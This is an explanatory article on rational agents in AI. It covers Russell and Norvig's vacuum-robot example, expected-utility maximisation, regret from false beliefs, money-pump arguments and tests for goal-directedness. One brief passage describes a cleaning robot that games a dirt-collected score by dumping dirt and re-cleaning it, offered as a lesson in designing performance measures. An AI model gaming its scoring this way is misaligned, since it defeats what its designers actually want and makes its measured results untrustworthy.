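# Agents that sense and act, expected-utility rationality, and rational action on false beliefs

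## What makes a system an agent, and what makes an agent rational

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that can be viewed as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. The term covers people, robots, trading programs and, at the margin, clocks and pocket calculators. An agent need not act well or have beliefs. A rational agent does what has the best expected result, given what it has sensed so far and what it started with. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, this means choosing the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expectation is calculated from the agent's own probabilities. Those probabilities can be wrong, so an agent can choose rationally and still get an outcome to which it assigns low utility.

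Both definitions usually come from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, now in its fourth edition (2021).

### The two-room vacuum cleaner

Russell and Norvig's textbook defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through actuators. A person has eyes and ears for sensors, and hands, legs and a voice for actuators. A program senses by receiving files and network packets, and acts by writing files and sending packets. The words "can be viewed" make the definition very permissive. This is deliberate, because Russell and Norvig intend it as a tool for analysing systems, not for dividing the world into agents and non-agents. One can view a calculator as an agent that displays 4 on sensing "2 + 2 =", but doing so teaches us nothing about calculators.

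They introduce the rest of their vocabulary with a toy, a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two rooms, A and B. At each step the robot senses which room it is in and whether that room is dirty. This pair is its percept, and its percept sequence is everything it has sensed so far, in order. It can go left, go right, suck up dirt or do nothing. The agent function is the rule that gives an action for every possible percept sequence. One can picture it as a table, and for a simple robot the table begins like this:

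| Percept sequence | Action |
|---|---|
| A clean | go right |
| A dirty | suck |
| B clean | go left |
| B dirty | suck |
| A clean, then A clean | go right |
| A clean, then A dirty | suck |
| … | … |

With four possible percepts, a robot that runs for 1,000 steps needs a table of more than 10^602 rows. A two-line program can fill in every row: if the room is dirty, suck; otherwise, go to the other room. The textbook distinguishes the agent program, which physically runs, from the function it implements. Many programs can implement the same function.

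Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe the same picture mathematically. The agent function maps each history of percepts to an action. The environment has a state, a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a filter that determines how much of the state reaches the sensors. They start from what the agent does and leave open whether it thinks, so two robots with the same agent function are equally rational even if one plans and the other looks up answers.

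Filling in the right-hand column differently gives a different agent, and comparing agents requires a score. The performance measure is the standard by which a designer or outside observer scores what happens in the environment. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the corresponding chapter of the first edition, considered asking the agent how satisfied it was with its own performance, but rejected the idea because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves. Outside scoring matters a good deal when an agent has false beliefs, because a robot then gets no credit for merely believing that the floor is clean.

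The textbook's general advice to designers is to choose a performance measure that scores the state of the environment they want, not the behaviour they imagine would bring it about. If a cleaning robot is scored by the amount of dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift, its best strategy is to clean up the dirt, dump it on the floor and clean it up again. A better measure gives one point for each clean room at each time step.

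### The definition of rationality, then and now

Whatever it has sensed so far, a rational agent in the sense of Russell and Norvig must "select an action that is expected to maximize its performance measure". It forms that expectation "given the evidence" of its percepts, together with any knowledge that its designer built in. What is rational at a given moment therefore depends on four things:

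- the performance measure;
- the agent's prior knowledge of the environment;
- the actions the agent can perform;
- its percept sequence to date.

Changing any of them can change whether the same robot is rational. Russell and Norvig assume that the robot earns one point per clean room per step over 1,000 steps, that it knows the layout but not where the dirt is, that clean rooms stay clean, and that its sensors are accurate. Under these assumptions, the two-line program is rational. If both rooms start dirty and points are awarded after each action, the robot vacuums, moves, vacuums again, and ends with 1,998 points out of 2,000. No agent could do better, because cleaning two rooms takes at least three steps. The robot then moves back and forth between clean rooms for the remaining 997 steps. If it loses a point for every move, the same program is irrational, because its total falls to 1,000,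 while a robot that stays put once both rooms are clean finishes with 1,997.

The 1995 first edition differs slightly in wording. It uses "effectors" for actuators and defines an "ideal rational agent", which should "do whatever action is expected to maximize its performance measure". The newer "select an action" better allows for ties, where several actions are equally good. A more interesting change is in the list of four factors, where the current edition has prior knowledge of the environment and the first had what the agent knows about the environment. The earlier wording doesn't clearly separate what the agent knew at the start from what it has learned since.

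In both editions, "knowledge" must include false beliefs as well as true ones. The current edition recommends learning to make up for "partial or incorrect prior knowledge", and incorrect knowledge is false belief. So the textbook's definition already allows an agent to be rational on false premises. The first edition gives the example of a clock that shows the wrong time after its owner carries it from California to Australia. Russell and Norvig still call the clock rational because it has no sensors that could register the trip.

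The definition does not excuse someone who steps into a busy road without looking, even though they have no percept of the approaching truck. The textbook gives two reasons. Crossing is too risky given so uninformative a percept sequence, and looking is itself an available action that raises expected performance, so a rational agent would have looked first. Both reasons hold for an ordinary pedestrian, but they assume that the pedestrian assigns a fair probability to a truck coming. The case is different for an agent that is wrongly confident that the road is closed to traffic.

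### The expected-utility rule

To handle that case one has to say whose expectation "expected" refers to. Write z for a possible state of the world, u(a, z) for the utility of taking action a when the state is z, and Q(z) for the probability that the agent assigns to z. These probabilities are the agent's beliefs. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by Q:

E_Q[u(a)] = Σ_z Q(z) · u(a, z)

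The agent computes this for every available action and takes the action with the highest value, a_Q. As Russell and Subramanian put it, the expectation follows the agent's own beliefs, so even perfect rationality does not require omniscience. The textbook's phrase "given the evidence" differs a little, because an agent might hold beliefs that its evidence does not support. Philosophers therefore judge acts by belief, by evidence or by fact, and these standards can lead to different judgments when someone mistakes petrol for gin. The textbook's definition and the decision-theoretic rule agree for an agent that starts from its built-in probabilities and updates them correctly on everything it senses.

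The utility function u is the agent's own ranking of outcomes, whereas the performance measure belongs to the observer. Russell and Norvig describe the utility function as essentially an internalisation of the performance measure, and add a proviso: an agent that maximises its utility is rational by the external measure if the two agree. (They also note that the vacuum robot manages without any explicit utility function; whether every agent has one in some looser sense is a question that the thermostat raises.)

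The classical argument for maximizing expected utility, rather than guarding against the worst case or planning for the most likely one, is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states it for preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Suppose the agent can compare any two lotteries and its preferences never run in a circle. Suppose also that a small change in the probabilities never abruptly reverses a preference, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. Then there is a utility function such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The function is unique up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

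The theorem takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given. Its four conditions constrain how the agent's preferences relate to one another, but they don't require its probabilities to be accurate, so an agent could satisfy all four while being wrong about nearly everything.

Teaching material sometimes fails to distinguish an agent's own probabilities from the actual frequencies of environments. For example, *Making Simple Decisions*, a set of University of Washington slides, states that an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function matches its performance measure will score as high as possible on average across the environments it might face. This is true if the average weights each environment by the agent's own probability for it. If the environments occur in other proportions, the claim fails, and regret measures by how much.

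### How a probability can be false

An agent that gives a floor a 5% chance of being dirty should expect to find dirt one time in twenty, so a dirty floor does not refute its belief. Calling a belief of this kind false therefore needs some explanation. The clearest case is an agent that is confidently wrong because it puts nearly all its probability on a state that is not the actual one. In other cases, no single probability is near 0 or 1, but the agent's probabilities are based on a mistaken account of how the world works.

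Levine uses the term "world-model" for an agent's account of which states of the world produce which observations and how its actions change the state. This account may be wrong. His example is a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone's goal is harmless and its planning may be sound, but it sets the pizza down in traffic. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, does not prevent such errors by itself, because an agent that applies it correctly within a wrong world-model will still derive a wrong belief.

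We can measure the error in Q by comparing it with P, the probabilities that hold in the world. It helps to read P as a frequency, since on any single morning room B is either dirty or it isn't. If room B is dirty on 60 of every 100 mornings when the robot has sensed exactly what it sensed today, P(dirty) is 60%. *Serialization Tax in Shared-Latent Exchangeable Decisions* (2026), a machine-learning paper that proves a result about the loss from using wrong probabilities, likewise conditions the true and estimated distributions on the same observed information. This separates ignorance from error. A robot that assigns 60% on those mornings doesn't know whether B is dirty, but its belief isn't false, whereas a robot that assigns 5% is mistaken.

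With P in hand, the true expected utility of an action is E_P[u(a)], the same average with the world's weights in place of the agent's. Call the action that maximises it a_P. The regret of the agent's choice is

regret = E_P[u(a_P)] − E_P[u(a_Q)]

Both terms use P, so regret measures the two actions against the same true standard. Regret is never negative, because a_P is by definition the best action under P.

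Actual utility differs from expected utility because it is the utility of what in fact happens, including the effects of luck. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic, and starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and crushes him. His actual utility is very low, but he was correct to believe that falling doors are extremely rare, so the true expected utility of crossing was high and his regret was zero. The first edition adds that a pedestrian with radar for detecting falling doors, or a steel cage strong enough to withstand them, would have been more successful but no more rational.

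The two kinds of failure differ in whether they would recur if the action were repeated. If the man crossed that street on a thousand quiet days, he would almost certainly arrive every time, whereas the drone would leave a pizza on the highway every time it flew its route with the same map.

### To check room B or not

Suppose the vacuum robot is in room A, which is clean, and has to decide whether to check room B. Going there lowers its utility by 2, and if it finds dirt, it cleans it up with no further loss. Leaving B dirty lowers its utility by 10.

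| Action | If B is dirty | If B is clean | Expected at 5% dirt | Expected at 60% dirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check B | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Stay in A | −10 | 0 | −0.5 | −6 |

Checking costs 2 either way. Staying costs, on average, 10 times the probability of dirt. So checking pays whenever that probability is above 20%.

Suppose the designer set the robot's probability at 5%, which was reasonable at the time, but the household has since acquired a dog and the true probability is now 60%. The robot expects to lose 0.5 by staying and 2 by checking, so it stays, as the expected-utility rule prescribes. It actually loses 6 on average. An agent with the correct belief would check and lose 2, so the regret is −2 − (−6) = 4.

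The robot also expected a loss of 0.5 but lost 6 on average, an error of 5.5. This error is larger than the regret because even the best available action would have led to some loss. On any single morning, the robot loses either 10 or nothing. On the 40 mornings in 100 when B is clean, it does better than the robot with the correct belief, which loses 2 on a wasted trip. A good result on one morning is therefore weak evidence that the belief behind the choice was sound.

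Now suppose a robot puts the chance of dirt at 10% when the truth is 15%. It expects an average loss of 1 when the true average is 1.5. But a robot with the correct belief would also have stayed in A, so the regret is zero. *Serialization Tax in Shared-Latent Exchangeable Decisions* has a starker example, in which an agent has to name the likelier of two outcomes. The agent gives the same answer whether it puts the probability of one outcome at 60% or at the true 90%, so the error of 30 percentage points adds no loss.

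In the vacuum example, the robot's belief affects regret only through whether it is above or below 20%. If the truth is 60%, a robot that believes 21% has no regret, while one that believes 19% has a regret of 4, the same as one that believes 5%. Overestimating the dirt can waste at most 2 on a needless trip, while underestimating it can lose up to 8 more than necessary. A designer who is unsure of the figure and cares only about limiting the worst outcome of a wrong setting would therefore do better to set it high.

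A false belief can also keep an agent from finding out that it is false. Suppose a camera in room B could tell the robot, for a fee of 1, whether the room is dirty. The robot puts the chance of dirt at 5%, so it expects an average loss of 0.5 without the camera. With the camera, it would make the trip only when the room is dirty, and it expects an average loss of 0.1 before the fee. It therefore values the information at 0.4 and declines. In fact, the camera would cut its average loss from 6 to 1.2 before the fee, so the information is worth 4.8. The textbook's advice to look before crossing has the same problem, because the agent works out the value of looking from the beliefs that looking might correct.

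### How much a false belief can cost

For a single choice, the limit on regret depends on how far apart P and Q are and how much is at stake.

Total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. Equivalently, it is half the sum of the absolute differences over all states. For the robot that believes 5% when the truth is 60%, it is 0.55. Let R be the range of the utilities, the highest minus the lowest, which here is 0 − (−10) = 10. Then

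regret ≤ 2 · R · TV(P, Q)

The proof uses the fact that if a quantity varies over a range of at most R, its averages under P and Q differ by at most R · TV(P, Q). This is because turning P into Q means moving a total probability of TV(P, Q) from some states to others, and each unit of probability moved changes the average by at most R.

Now add and subtract the agent's own estimates of the two actions. The regret splits into three parts:

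regret = (E_P[u(a_P)] − E_Q[u(a_P)]) + (E_Q[u(a_P)] − E_Q[u(a_Q)]) + (E_Q[u(a_Q)] − E_P[u(a_Q)])

- E_P[u(a_P)] − E_Q[u(a_P)] is the amount by which the agent underrates the truly best action. By the preliminary fact it is at most R · TV(P, Q), or 5.5 in the example. Its real value there is 0, because checking costs 2 whether B is clean or dirty and no error about the dirt can distort that.
- E_Q[u(a_P)] − E_Q[u(a_Q)] compares the two actions by the agent's own probabilities. It cannot be positive, since the agent chose a_Q as the best action under Q. In the example it is −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5.
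- E_Q[u(a_Q)] − E_P[u(a_Q)] is the amount by which the agent overrates the action it takes. It too is at most 5.5, and in the example it reaches that limit: −0.5 − (−6) = 5.5.

The parts add up to 0 − 1.5 + 5.5 = 4, as they should, and the bound is 5.5 + 0 + 5.5 = 11.

*Serialization Tax in Shared-Latent Exchangeable Decisions* proves the result in this way for utilities between 0 and 1, where R is 1 and the limit is twice the total variation distance. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019), which studies classifiers that may answer with a set of labels, reaches the same limit but writes it as the sum of the absolute errors in the estimated probabilities, which equals twice the total variation distance. The general version needs the factor R because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 100 multiplies both the regret and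 R by 100 but doesn't change the agent's choices.

The bound of 11 is loose for a regret of 4, but the factor of 2 in 2R · TV(P, Q) cannot be reduced in general. Suppose a bet on a coin pays 1 for a correct call and 0 otherwise. The agent believes the coin is fair, so it is indifferent between the two calls, and it happens to call tails. In fact, heads comes up 60% of the time. The total variation distance is 0.1 and R is 1, so the bound is 0.2. The regret is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which equals the bound. This happens because the agent underrates heads and overrates tails by equal amounts, and it expects the same payoff from either call.

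The bound ensures that a small error in the probabilities causes at most a small loss, but a large error may still cause none. It also assumes that the agent picks the best action by its own probabilities. If the agent falls short of that by ε, measured by those same probabilities, *Serialization Tax in Shared-Latent Exchangeable Decisions* adds ε to the limit. Under the expected-utility rule, ε is the loss from irrationality, meaning the agent's failure to act on its beliefs, and the rest is the loss from mistaken beliefs. Researchers can try to measure ε separately. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates a language-model agent's beliefs about the state it is in and computes how much expected value its action gives up relative to the best single action under those estimated beliefs. A small gap shows that the action fits the estimated beliefs, but not whether the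 beliefs are true.

In practice ε is rarely zero. Russell and Subramanian point out that computing which action to choose takes time, so perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. A chess program that would eventually find the right move may take 10^50 times too long to find it. Russell and Subramanian prefer to judge a program by whether it is the best one its hardware can run in its environment. That standard is sensible for engineers, but it makes the effect of a false belief harder to isolate, which is a reason to keep the idealised rule when studying false beliefs.

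The limit of 2 · R · TV(P, Q) also covers only one decision. Over many decisions the errors can compound, because each wrong prediction about the next step feeds into the predictions about later ones. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) studies a perfect expected-utility maximiser whose belief has an absolute error of ε relative to the correct one (here ε measures error in belief, not the shortfall in choice above). To show that its limit on the loss is tight, the paper constructs a case in which expected utility at the k-th step shrinks as (1 − 2ε)^k, apart from any discounting of the future. With an error of 0.05, the factor is 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten.

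## A thermostat: sensing and acting without a utility function or a model of the world

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches a heater on or off, so it meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent. Its agent function turns the heater on if the temperature is below the set point and off otherwise. It keeps no record of earlier readings, assigns no probabilities, doesn't rank outcomes, and has no model of what heaters do. Yet it holds the room near 20°C, much as an agent would if it wanted that temperature and knew how to achieve it. This raises the question of whether the thermostat maximises expected utility without having a utility function.

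The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook describes two simpler machines that raise the same question. One is a clock, which is a degenerate agent because its percept sequence is always empty. Suppose its maker had foreseen the owner's trip to Australia and built in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment. The clock would show the correct time, but Russell and Norvig would attribute the intelligence to its designer. The other is a calculator's square-root key, which should respond to a number by displaying its square root to, say, 15 decimal places. A few lines of code can do this by starting with a guess of 1 and improving it. The code needs no representation of the standard by which we judge the display.

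Lloyd and Sears, in *An Architecture for Rational Agents*, remark that requiring a system to turn percept sequences into actions "barely constrains" how it is built, and they also require it to maximise expected utility. How much this second requirement constrains the design depends on which utility functions one allows.

### Everything maximises something

Take any deterministic agent function f. Call the full record of percepts and actions a history, and define

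u(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one that f prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

We can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the system acts as the thermostat would, and 0 to every other history. The thermostat's expected utility is then 1 whatever probabilities we assign to its percepts. No policy can do better, because 1 is the maximum, so the thermostat maximises expected utility. The same argument applies to a stopped clock and to a chess program that resigns on its first move. For a system that acts at random, we can use a constant utility function, which makes every action equally good.

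The argument is valid, but its conclusion excludes no behaviour, so it doesn't help us predict what a system will do next. It also makes mistakes impossible. Under this u, following f is best under any probabilities, true or false, so regret is zero in every environment, even for the vacuum robot that left room B dirty.

The claim has content only if we restrict the utility function. We could let utility depend only on what happens in the world, not on which actions the system took. For the thermostat, utility might be minus the number of degrees between the room's temperature and 20°C. A thermostat that heats a room already at 25°C does not maximise this function. We could also require a single utility function to account for behaviour in many different environments, or require its description to be shorter than the behaviour it explains. The 1-or-0 function fails this last requirement because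 we can't state u without first stating f.

The thermostat's lack of an internal utility function doesn't settle whether it is rational in the expected-utility sense. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, points out that the expected-utility principle specifies which acts to choose and places no condition on how the choice is made. People who brush their teeth out of habit may be maximising expected utility without calculating anything. The textbook adds that if we take preferences as basic, the principle reduces to constraints on preferences.

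### Coherent preferences and false beliefs

The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern makes those constraints exact. Write A ≻ B if the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B if it likes A at least as much. Write pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. In the form used by Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the four axioms are:

- Completeness: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
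- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, neither of them 0 or 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u.

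A householder's preferences about room temperature show how u is constructed. Suppose 20°C is her best outcome and 10°C her worst, with utilities of 1 and 0. By continuity, there is some gamble between 20°C and 10°C that she likes exactly as much as getting 17°C for sure. If that gamble gives her 20°C with a probability of 80%, the utility of 17°C is 0.8. By independence, we can replace 17°C with this gamble in any larger lottery. Replacing every intermediate temperature in the same way reduces each lottery to a gamble between 20°C and 10°C, and the probability of getting 20°C is the lottery's expected utility.

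The theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. Levine's example is a complete trajectory, including the agent's actions. With outcomes that detailed, the 1-or-0 function is possible again, so anyone who wants a prediction from the theorem must first choose a coarser list of outcomes, such as temperatures.

The statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices, rather than taking the probabilities as given. The choices are among acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Roughly, an agent that would rather win £10 if room B is dirty than win £10 if a die lands on six treats dirt in room B as more likely than a six. Enough choices of this kind determine a numerical probability that the room is dirty. An agent whose choices satisfy Savage's axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, with one utility function and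 one set of probabilities.

Those probabilities must be coherent, but they needn't be accurate. Savage's method would assign the vacuum robot its mistaken 5%. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a world-model fitted to behaviour in this way is no evidence of what, if anything, the agent has learned about how its environment actually works. They note that one may even be able to fit a utility function and a world-model to a policy that picks its actions at random.

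### Money pumps

The usual argument that an agent's preferences should obey the axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a trader a penny for any swap it prefers. It starts with A, then pays to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. It now has A again but is three pence poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

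A house can have much the same fault if its heater runs below 22°C and its air conditioner runs above 20°C. At 21°C both are running, and the owner pays for electricity that doesn't change the room's temperature. Levine suggests that competition may eliminate agents with exploitable inconsistencies over time, so that the survivors look like maximisers even if nobody designed them that way.

A trader only has to know an agent's preferences to work a money pump. To exploit the agent's false beliefs, the trader has to know something the agent doesn't. For example, someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time can profit on average by betting on heads against an agent that thinks the coin is fair. Money-pump arguments therefore give an agent a reason to be consistent, but no reason to expect its beliefs to be true.

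Bales examines a popular argument that applies money pumps to future AI systems as capable as people. In his reconstruction, each of the four axioms has a money pump behind it, and sufficiently capable systems will not let themselves be exploited. They will therefore satisfy the axioms and behave as if maximising expected utility. He adds a condition for the conclusion to be of any use, which is that modelling the systems in this way must help us predict what they do. (The 1-or-0 utility function fails that condition.)

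Bales thinks the argument fails at its first step, because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Consider an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would take B for certain over any gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. It will pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10%, 0.1% or 0.01%. The agent gets something for each penny, so it faces no guaranteed loss, though its choices may look odd. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and doubts that capable AI systems would necessarily avoid it. Completeness is also disputed. Elliott Thornley has argued that no money pump supports it for AI, while Bales suspects that one does.

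An agent that violates only continuity still resembles an expected-utility maximiser, except that it treats some outcomes as infinitely worse than others. An agent that violates completeness differs more, because it has no ranking of some pairs of options for a utility function to represent. Bales thinks the simple argument fails but that its failure points to better versions.

None of this applies to the thermostat. It has one kind of percept and two actions, and nobody can offer it a trade. Deciding whether it is worth describing as pursuing a goal requires a test based on behaviour.

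### Telling agents from devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that the difference lies in how we explain a system. In the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act on them. The intentional stance is useful for chess players but not for stones. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola.

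Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. For them a "device" is a system best described by its responses to inputs, and an "agent" is one best described by what it optimises. (Both are agents in the textbook's sense.) They start with even odds, work out how probable the observed actions are under each kind of description, and apply Bayes's rule:

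P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent averages the probability of the actions over a set of possible goals, and M_device averages it over a set of possible response rules.

They tried this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move from the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move, which allows about 10^14 deterministic rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the best route, with occasional errors. Converted into odds, their results were:

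| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The slow trip to the blue balloon still counts as agent-like because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then changed course and went to the green one. The triangle scored as an agent if the agent hypothesis allowed a change of goal, and as a device otherwise.

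Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the set point, start heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature near the set point". AlphaGo's policy network, which can play strong Go without searching ahead, is a clear case for the intentional stance. It also only reacts to its input, but its response rule is a vast list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is a few words long.

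Comparing lengths also deals with the 1-or-0 utility function, which contains the whole response rule and so is no shorter than the rule itself. But the paper reports that the problem can return if a test penalises devices for the computing time they need and doesn't penalise agents for planning. Almost everything can then look like an agent. The paper's remedy is to penalise long goals more heavily, which works but is a matter of choice. The paper acknowledges that the verdict depends on the observer's prior and background knowledge.

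In the maze experiments, every agent hypothesis also assumes that the agent plans with the true map. A triangle that headed efficiently for a door that wasn't there would be judged less likely to be an agent because its map was false. The general framework does allow for agents with imperfect models of their environment.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that the test considers only what a system actually does. A rock of the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the flow, but only by accident. And when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, describing its goal can't be shorter than describing the choice itself. The paper proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't qualify, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

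*Discovering Agents* gives the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and if it chooses left, 30%. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will choose left. An experimenter can work out what the mouse is deciding and what it is after by making such changes one at a time and recording which of them alter its rule for choosing.

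The words "that knows about the change" are essential. A mouse on reversed ice that has had no chance to notice the change will keep choosing to go right and missing the cheese. Kenton and colleagues treat a change that comes after the mouse has settled its policy as a separate kind of experiment, in which failure to adapt is no evidence against agency. Their test can therefore distinguish a system that has a false belief from one that has no belief to correct, provided that somebody can inform the system of the change, which for a person takes only a sentence.

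*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes three criticisms of this test. Under the test, the mouse model with variables for the ice and the cheese rule contains an agent and the model without those variables does not, "despite them being essentially the same causal model". The test also assumes that some variables represent utilities, and it gives a yes or no answer where a degree would fit better. The paper proposes a continuous measure instead.

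### Wiring the thermostat to a cooler

Levine applies this kind of test to the thermostat by connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat switches the air conditioner on, which lowers the temperature further, so the air conditioner stays on.

Suppose the set point is 20°C and the room, now at 19°C, loses 1 degree an hour to the outside. The machine adds or removes 3 degrees an hour, and the thermostat selects an action once an hour. Utility is minus the number of degrees between the room's temperature and 20°C after two hours.

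| Wiring and policy | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater, run by the thermostat | 21°C | 20°C | 0 |
| Cooler, run by the thermostat | 15°C | 11°C | −9 |
| Cooler, left off | 18°C | 17°C | −3 |

The thermostat's rule is the best possible with the heater, but has a regret of −3 − (−9) = 6 with the cooler. One can describe the rewired thermostat as an agent that falsely believes it controls a heater and chooses rationally given that belief. But the thermostat has no input for information about its wiring, and no percept would change its rule.

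Kenton and colleagues had already made this point with a heater converted into a cooler. The thermostat alone fails their test, but its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. The researchers say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. The learned policy is frozen after training and will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but retraining would produce a different policy. Much of the goal-directedness belongs to the makers, as with the clock built for a trip to Australia.

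### What an agent needs to know to survive rewiring

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a famous cybernetics theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is much weaker than its title, and it doesn't show that a working thermostat is a model of its room. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that it shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and a function that gives the same action in every state would qualify.

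Their own theorem starts from Levine's kind of test. A causal model consists of a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and the probabilities of each variable given its causes. An intervention changes one mechanism and leaves the others alone. For example, seeing smoke raises the probability of fire, but making smoke with a machine doesn't.

Suppose an agent faces a family of local interventions. Each one fixes a variable at a chosen value, transforms its value by a set rule, or hides some of the agent's observations. The family also includes random mixtures of these. The agent is told which intervention is in force and chooses a policy without any practice in the changed environment. If its regret is at most δ under every intervention, an observer who knows its utility function can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its policies alone. The model covers every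 variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly. Its errors are at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments for a patient who has either disease 1 or disease 2, and the doctor can't tell which. A treatment cures the patient only if it matches the disease and the patient responds to it. 90% of patients with disease 1 respond, and 60% of patients with disease 2 do. We admit patients so that a fraction α of them has disease 1, and tell the doctor what α is. Treatment 1 then cures 0.9α of the patients and treatment 2 cures 0.6(1 − α). These are equal at α = 0.4, so a doctor who knows the response rates will switch from treatment 2 to treatment 1 as α rises past 0.4. An observer who sees this switch can infer that the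 response rates are in the ratio 3 to 2. Other interventions give further equations, until all the probabilities are known.

A second doctor believes that the two response rates are equal, and so switches at α = 0.5. When α is between 0.4 and 0.5, this doctor prescribes the wrong treatment, and the regret reaches 0.15 just before the switch. The false belief causes no regret at other values of α. A doctor whose regret stays below, say, 0.1 for every α cannot hold this belief.

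Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret under such interventions. The regret grows in proportion to the model's error.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its score. This holds for a diagnosis or a forecast but not for a thermostat, whose decision changes the temperature. The paper that proves the theorem says the result should extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title announces this extension. The theorem also assumes that the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise the agent has nothing to adapt to. It has exceptions in finely tuned environments, such as one in which a variable affects the spread of the utility but never its average,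 so that no choice ever depends on that variable.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent does well under every local intervention on every relevant variable, which few real systems come close to doing. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that handles a smaller set of changes has learned part of the causal model. Telling the agent about a change, by contrast, only makes its task easier, so an agent that does well without being told needs at least as much knowledge as one that is told.

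The 2025 sequel keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that sees the full state of its environment and can pursue any goal made up of as many as n steps in sequence, including goals of the form "achieve this or that". For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a certain next state. An observer can then recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

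√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. The agent's choice shows which option is more likely to succeed. If P is 0.5, n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105. An agent with δ at 0.9 may fail far more often, but if it can handle goals of 5,001 steps, it must still have P right to within about 0.03.

At n = 1 the formula gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove that no other formula could give one, because optimal behaviour on goals that the agent must achieve at the very next step puts no bound on any transition probability. An agent that only looks one step ahead therefore doesn't need a world-model. They also tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the average error of the recovered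 model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

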